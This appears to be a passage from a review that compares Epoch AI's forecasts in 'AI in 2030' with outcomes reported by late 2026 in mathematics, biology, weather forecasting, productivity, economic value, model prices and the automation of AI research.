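FrontierMath contains problems up to expert level, each with an answer that a program can check, usually a number or a short expression. Epoch forecast that models could solve it as early as 2027. The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part, was about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier in September 2026. Epoch declared the tier saturated, at least three months before the earliest date it had forecast.

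Epoch called it only "plausible" that AI would prove substantive new results without human help before 2030. It cited the mathematician Richard Borcherds's guess that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years.

AI began settling major open problems in mathematics in 2026. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Its proof, found with AI, came in November. In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), the model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems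 as resolved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

These results also weaken the suspicion that OpenAI's models did well on FrontierMath because OpenAI had access to the solutions. Open problems have no known solutions, so none could have leaked into the training data.

Epoch could put a date on its FrontierMath forecast because the benchmark has many problems of varying difficulty. Models solved the easier ones first, so scores rose over time and Epoch could extrapolate them. An open problem yields only zeros until it is solved, and a record of zeros fits an S-curve that takes off in 2027 as well as one that takes off in 2060. Epoch noted that no systematic benchmark existed for proving substantial theorems, so it had no partial scores to use instead.

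AI may also become able to complete long proofs suddenly. Suppose, as a simplification, that a proof needs 50 steps and that a model has the same, independent chance of getting each one right. At 90% accuracy per step, it completes the proof about once in 200 attempts. At 99%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Models can therefore improve steadily on short problems but appear to make no progress on long ones until shortly before they can solve them.

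The forecast for everyday mathematical work was also too cautious. Epoch expected AI to help mathematicians formalise proof sketches by 2030, which means rewriting them in a language a computer can check. In 2025 most formalisation projects were still working on the statements of undergraduate and competition problems. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the company's new model had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Epoch had worried that mathematicians would struggle to check large numbers of AI results unless formal proofs became more common. AI that writes formal proofs eases that problem, although people still have to decide which results matter.

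### Molecular biology

Epoch's three biology forecasts concern different tasks:

- PoseBusters tests whether a model can predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, fits against a protein. Epoch counted only results in which the model had to find the binding site itself, and expected a solution within a few years.
- ProtocolQA asks questions about laboratory procedures. Epoch used a version without multiple-choice answers and forecast a solution by 2030, with large uncertainty.
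- Predicting whether any two proteins will interact had no suitable benchmark, so Epoch drew only an illustrative curve. Current methods often predicted interactions that do not occur.

None of these forecasts has reached its target date. Even a perfect score on PoseBusters would leave much of the practical problem of predicting small-molecule binding unsolved. Epoch cites a test on more realistic data in which models barely beat chance. Models do worst on proteins unlike those in their training data. A model that answers every ProtocolQA question could help a scientist find the error in a failed experiment, but someone would still have to repeat the experiment.

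Epoch AI expects that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025, mostly because a new drug typically takes eight years to get through clinical trials and approval. Even an excellent drug designed by AI in September 2025, when the report came out, would normally not reach patients until about 2033. The forecast could therefore be right even if AI proves useful for drug discovery. It could be wrong if AI found a new use for an existing drug, or if regulators sped up approval.

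AI could have a greater effect before and during trials. One study cited by Epoch found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target and the first trials. About half of the remaining candidates fail at each of three trial phases, so about one in eight succeeds. If better-designed drugs raised the success rate to 60% per phase, more than one in five would succeed.

Safety rules, which Epoch doesn't list among the obstacles to using AI in science, may also slow adoption. Anthropic sells its strongest model to the public with safeguards against biological misuse. Biomedical researchers who want the version without those safeguards must apply for access.

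### Weather forecasting

By 2025, AI weather forecasts matched or beat the best conventional ones over periods from hours to weeks. Conventional models simulate the physics of the atmosphere on supercomputers, while AI models learn patterns from past weather and need far less computing power to run. DeepMind's GenCast produces a forecast in eight minutes on one chip. Epoch AI cites results in which AI was 10–30% better for variables such as temperature, wind and rain.

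Epoch expected more progress in weather forecasting from better calibration and from predicting rare events than from forecasting further ahead. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Rare events such as severe hurricanes are difficult to predict because historical records contain few examples to learn from. Forecasts can reach only so far ahead because small errors in measuring today's weather grow until they make the forecast useless. Researchers had long put the limit at two to three weeks, though some recent work suggests that this is too pessimistic.

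Epoch set no target score or date for either improvement, so this forecast is hard to test. Epoch is more specific about data. It says that AI weather models train on reconstructions of past weather that conventional models help to produce, and that better forecasts will need new measurements. Governments and companies would have to fund the sensors, get permission to install them and share the readings quickly. By one estimate Epoch cites, better hurricane forecasts saved the United States $70 billion between 2007 and 2020.

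### Productivity

Epoch expects that by 2030, AI assistants will raise researchers' day-to-day productivity on work without experiments by at least 10–20%. The web summary is less specific about timing, saying that AI "would eventually lead to" such a gain.

Epoch AI traces the figure to software trials by Cui and colleagues (2025), which began testing GitHub's coding assistant Copilot in late 2023. It also considered seven studies reviewed by Becker and colleagues (2025) at METR. Six found gains of 20–70%. The seventh, METR's own trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025, found that AI slowed them down by about 20%. Epoch thought this trial might have the most thorough method, but still took a 20% gain as its starting point.

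The forecast therefore takes the effect of a 2023 tool on programmers and applies it to scientists in 2030. It could be too low if tools get better, or too high if scientists' work is harder to automate than programming. The range also leaves out the possibility that METR's result is typical of experts working on code they know well.

METR's later review of AI-written fixes suggests one reason for the slowdown. The slowdown was surprising because the best models at the time of the trial could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. If maintainers would reject many of those solutions, developers may have spent much of the time they saved on checking and repairing code. But the review did not measure working time, so it cannot show whether the slowdown continued with newer models.

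### What automation could be worth

Epoch AI also estimated AI's value to the whole economy. Its model treats the economy as a fixed set of tasks, about 34% of which people in the United States can do remotely, and assumes that AI multiplies the amount of work done on some of those tasks. In the model, doubling output in a tenth of remote tasks raises GDP by 1–2%, and doubling it in half of them raises GDP by 6–10%.

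A simple calculation gives a similar range. A tenth of 34% is 3.4% of all tasks. If labour accounts for 60% of the value of output and tasks can partly replace one another, GDP grows by a factor of

2^(0.034 × 0.6) ≈ 1.014

or about 1.4%. If extra work on one task can fully replace work on another, the gain is about 2%. If tasks depend heavily on each other, it falls to about 1%. A software company that doubles its programming but not its sales staff, for example, will probably not double its revenue.

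Epoch describes a gain of 1–2% as "trillions of dollars". In the United States, where GDP is about $30 trillion, that gain would be $300–600 billion a year. It would reach trillions only if applied to the whole world or added up over several years.

The model gives no date for these gains. Epoch doubts that companies could reorganise half of all remote work by 2030, and notes that online sales took about a decade to match the technology investments of 1999. The model also leaves out the way people spend more on hard-to-automate services as they become richer, which slows growth. But it also leaves out any gains from workers moving to tasks that AI cannot do.

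### The price of running models

The model assumes that computing costs much less than the human work it replaces. In support, Epoch cited evidence that the price of a given level of AI performance had been falling tenfold a year or faster. *The plunging price of thought*, a 2026 study by Epoch's David Roodman and Luke Emberson, found that this price fell by about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year, according to Stewart. The price of DNA sequencing fell only a quarter as fast.

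Epoch considered the possibility that harder tasks would need four to five times as much computing each year. With prices falling tenfold a year, the cost per task would still drop by a factor of 2 to 2.5 annually. At the newer rate, it would drop by a factor of about 3.

These savings apply to a fixed level of performance. Users who always want the best model benefit less, because each new one may need more computing power. Stewart cites Jason Li's estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30–60 million agents based on Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion based on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cost of automating a task therefore depends heavily on whether a cheap model can do it reliably.

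### Forecasts and status

| Forecast | Epoch's date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified solved | 2026 | Arguably met: 93.9% in April, but the benchmark is flawed |
| RE-Bench solved | 2027 | Not yet due |
| FrontierMath solved | As early as 2027 | Early: hardest tier saturated in September 2026 |
| AI proves substantive results without human help | Plausible before 2030 | Happened in 2026 |
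| AI helps to formalise proofs | By 2030 | Early: Fermat's Last Theorem formalised by November 2026 |
| PoseBusters solved | Within a few years | Not yet due |
| ProtocolQA solved | By 2030 | Not yet due |
| Reliable prediction of protein interactions | No firm date | Cannot be judged |
| Few if any approved drugs helped by the AI tools of 2025 | Through 2030 | Not yet due |
| Better weather calibration and rare-event forecasts | No date | No measurable target |
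| Productivity gain of at least 10–20% in desk research | By 2030 | Not yet due; evidence from software is mixed |
| Price of a given level of performance falls tenfold a year | Continuing trend | Faster: about 13-fold a year |

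## How readers responded and which objections have held up

Nobody appears to have published a long critique of *AI in 2030*, and Epoch does not appear to have published a scorecard for it. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which sets out five possible futures for British policymakers to use in planning, lists a different Epoch work, an essay arguing that increasing lead times will slow growth in training compute. That essay is more pessimistic than the report, so officials who cite Epoch are not necessarily relying on the report's forecasts.

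In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, director Jaime Sevilla and head of data Yafah Edelman also considered a slowdown in the growth of training compute, from 5 times a year to between 2.5 and 3 times, once developers stop lengthening their training runs. They still thought the largest run would reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. This is consistent with the slower rate, because reaching that size from Grok 4's level would take growth of about 2.7 times a year.

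### Adoption

One online commenter objected that reports of this kind blur the difference between what AI can do and how much of it an economy can use. The commenter argued that the later stages of an invention's spread are the hardest, because they depend on social and political change.

The commenter also appealed to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI does a share p of a job s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

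1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does half of a project ten times faster, for example, the whole project finishes only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take half as long as before.

Epoch AI had partly anticipated this. It wrote in the web summary that deployment "may significantly lag capabilities", and in the full report it rated four obstacles to adoption in each field. In the table below, a tick means the obstacle looks manageable, a cross means it could prevent adoption, and a question mark means Epoch was unsure. Double symbols mark firmer judgements.

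| Field | Reliability | Fitting into existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ |
| Mathematics | ✓ | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Biology: predicting molecules | ✘✘ | ✓✓ | ✓✓ | ✘✘ |
| Biology: desk research | ✘ | ✓ | ✓✓ | ✓ |
| Weather forecasting | ? | ✓✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Software does best because programmers can check code quickly and mistakes usually do little harm. Errors in predicted molecules are serious and hard to spot, and collecting better data requires experiments.

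Epoch is less careful when it forecasts that AI will be at least as important as the internet by 2030. This is a forecast of adoption, so benchmark trends cannot support it. Epoch bases it partly on AI companies' revenue growth and partly on the claim that AI has spread faster than any earlier technology.

People have taken up AI quickly. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 200 million in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. In October 2026 Stewart reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) writes that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%. But Todd finds that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, which is what most forecasters had predicted.

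Economists expect that gap between use and output to last. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists gave a 47% chance that 2030 would look most like a "moderate" scenario, in which AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and runs research laboratories with some human help. They gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

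Even so, they expected American GDP to stay close to its historical trend. Some noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they had spread widely. Others pointed to ageing populations, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. Their median forecast for long-run growth was 2.5% a year, rising to 3.5% in the rapid scenario. They were very uncertain about the rapid scenario, where their 80% ranges for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

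The survey contradicts Epoch less than it seems to. Epoch's lower estimate was that AI would raise GDP by 1–2%. Spread over five years, that would add only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which fits easily with the economists' forecast. Epoch's upper estimate of 6–10% would add 1.2 to 1.9 points a year, raising growth from about 2% to between 3% and 4%, close to the economists' rapid scenario. But Epoch doubted that companies could reorganise enough work by 2030 to achieve the larger gain.

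In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. If that gap keeps widening, solved benchmarks will be a poorer guide to the work AI can do. That would be a more serious problem for Epoch than slow adoption, because most of its curves come from tasks with checkable answers.

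### Whether the forecasts were too cautious

Todd argues that almost everyone underestimated AI over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

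Epoch's forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark can be compared with those of a forecasting panel, although Todd does not name Epoch among the groups that were scored. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, a month before Epoch's report came out, and predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel predicted lower scores. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch had said that models could solve the benchmark as early as 2027, so its simple curve was much closer than the panel's forecasts.

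Todd's explanation of the error also helps to explain Epoch's success. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Epoch's S-curve has almost this property. The quantity that grows steadily along it is

ln(s / (1 − s))

where s is the score. This quantity grows by 0.71 as the score rises from 2% to 4%. The same growth takes a score of 10% to about 18%, whereas a forecaster who simply added two points would expect 12%. People who extend low scores in a straight line will therefore tend to be too slow, if progress really follows an S-curve.

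Forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematical research. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Epoch's report called it plausible that AI would prove substantial results on its own before 2030, which was closer but too vague to score. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast went further, saying it would not be very surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years. The proof, found with AI, came in November 2026.

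Epoch can answer that it offered a minimum. A forecast that AI will do something by 2030 at the latest is not wrong if AI does it in 2026. But this defence covers only some of the report:

- Productivity gains of "at least" 10–20% are a true minimum, and faster progress cannot refute them.
- Dates for solving benchmarks come from curves with uncertainty bands on both sides, so progress can be too fast for them as well as too slow.
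- The forecast that few if any drugs approved by 2030 will have benefited from the AI tools of 2025 is a maximum, so faster progress could prove it wrong.

Epoch AI also calls the continuation of present trends the most likely outcome, which is a stronger claim than a minimum. Even a correct minimum can be of little use. Someone planning for AI that can help formalise proofs by 2030 would have been badly prepared for AI that settles major open problems in 2026.

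The objection that Epoch's forecasts were too cautious does not hold in every case. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI progress accelerates sharply, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was still about 70% when Epoch wrote its report that September. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project called progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow and estimated that events overall had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By October 2026, Todd put the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's.

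Forecasters as a group also overshot on one 2025 benchmark, where the best scores reached only about 80%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds it unlikely that faulty questions capped the scores, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. It advises forecasters as a whole against changing their views much in response to this miss. So Epoch's 2026 date for fixing software bugs was about right, and a more aggressive forecast was too early. Epoch was clearly too cautious about mathematics, and less so about chips and revenue.

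### AI that speeds up AI research

A trend can also break upwards. If AI takes over part of the work of improving AI, each advance could bring the next one sooner. Whether progress speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose that AI does all the research and that each doubling of total research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software r times. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, but more time if r is below 1, despite the extra researchers.

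Epoch AI gives this possibility more weight in the full report than in the web summary. In the report, it lists substantial automation of research among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend, and says that rapid automation is difficult to rule out. In the summary, it sees "no particular reason" to expect algorithms to improve faster, and adds that faster improvement would probably encourage developers to use more computing anyway. In both, it assumes that new algorithms and computing power work best together. If so, automated researchers would soon have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

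By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the laboratories' research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged by type of work from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring". In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

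These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of only 1.35. The speedup could be larger if AI also helps people with the remaining work, or smaller if they spend much time checking what it produces. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, found steady growth but no measurable acceleration.

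The length of software tasks that AI can complete has grown much faster than the 3.3 times a year that Epoch AI cited. METR measures this length by how long the tasks take people. According to METR figures quoted by the Government Office for Science, the length at which models succeed about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, or about 15-fold a year. The office cautions that this measure covers particular software tasks and does not mean that AI is equally independent in other work.

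Automated research is unlikely to explain most of that increase. Anthropic estimated that Claude was still leading less than 1% of the company's research in February 2026, when the period ended. Reasoning models, which arrived during that period, are a more likely cause, and Epoch had said such breakthroughs were hard to predict.

Broader measures show less sign of acceleration. Stewart found that Epoch's index of AI abilities was still rising at its usual pace in October 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten that trend, but one model is not enough to show that progress has sped up. Even the AI Futures Project, whose scenario is more aggressive, expects growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would offset part of any gain from automation.
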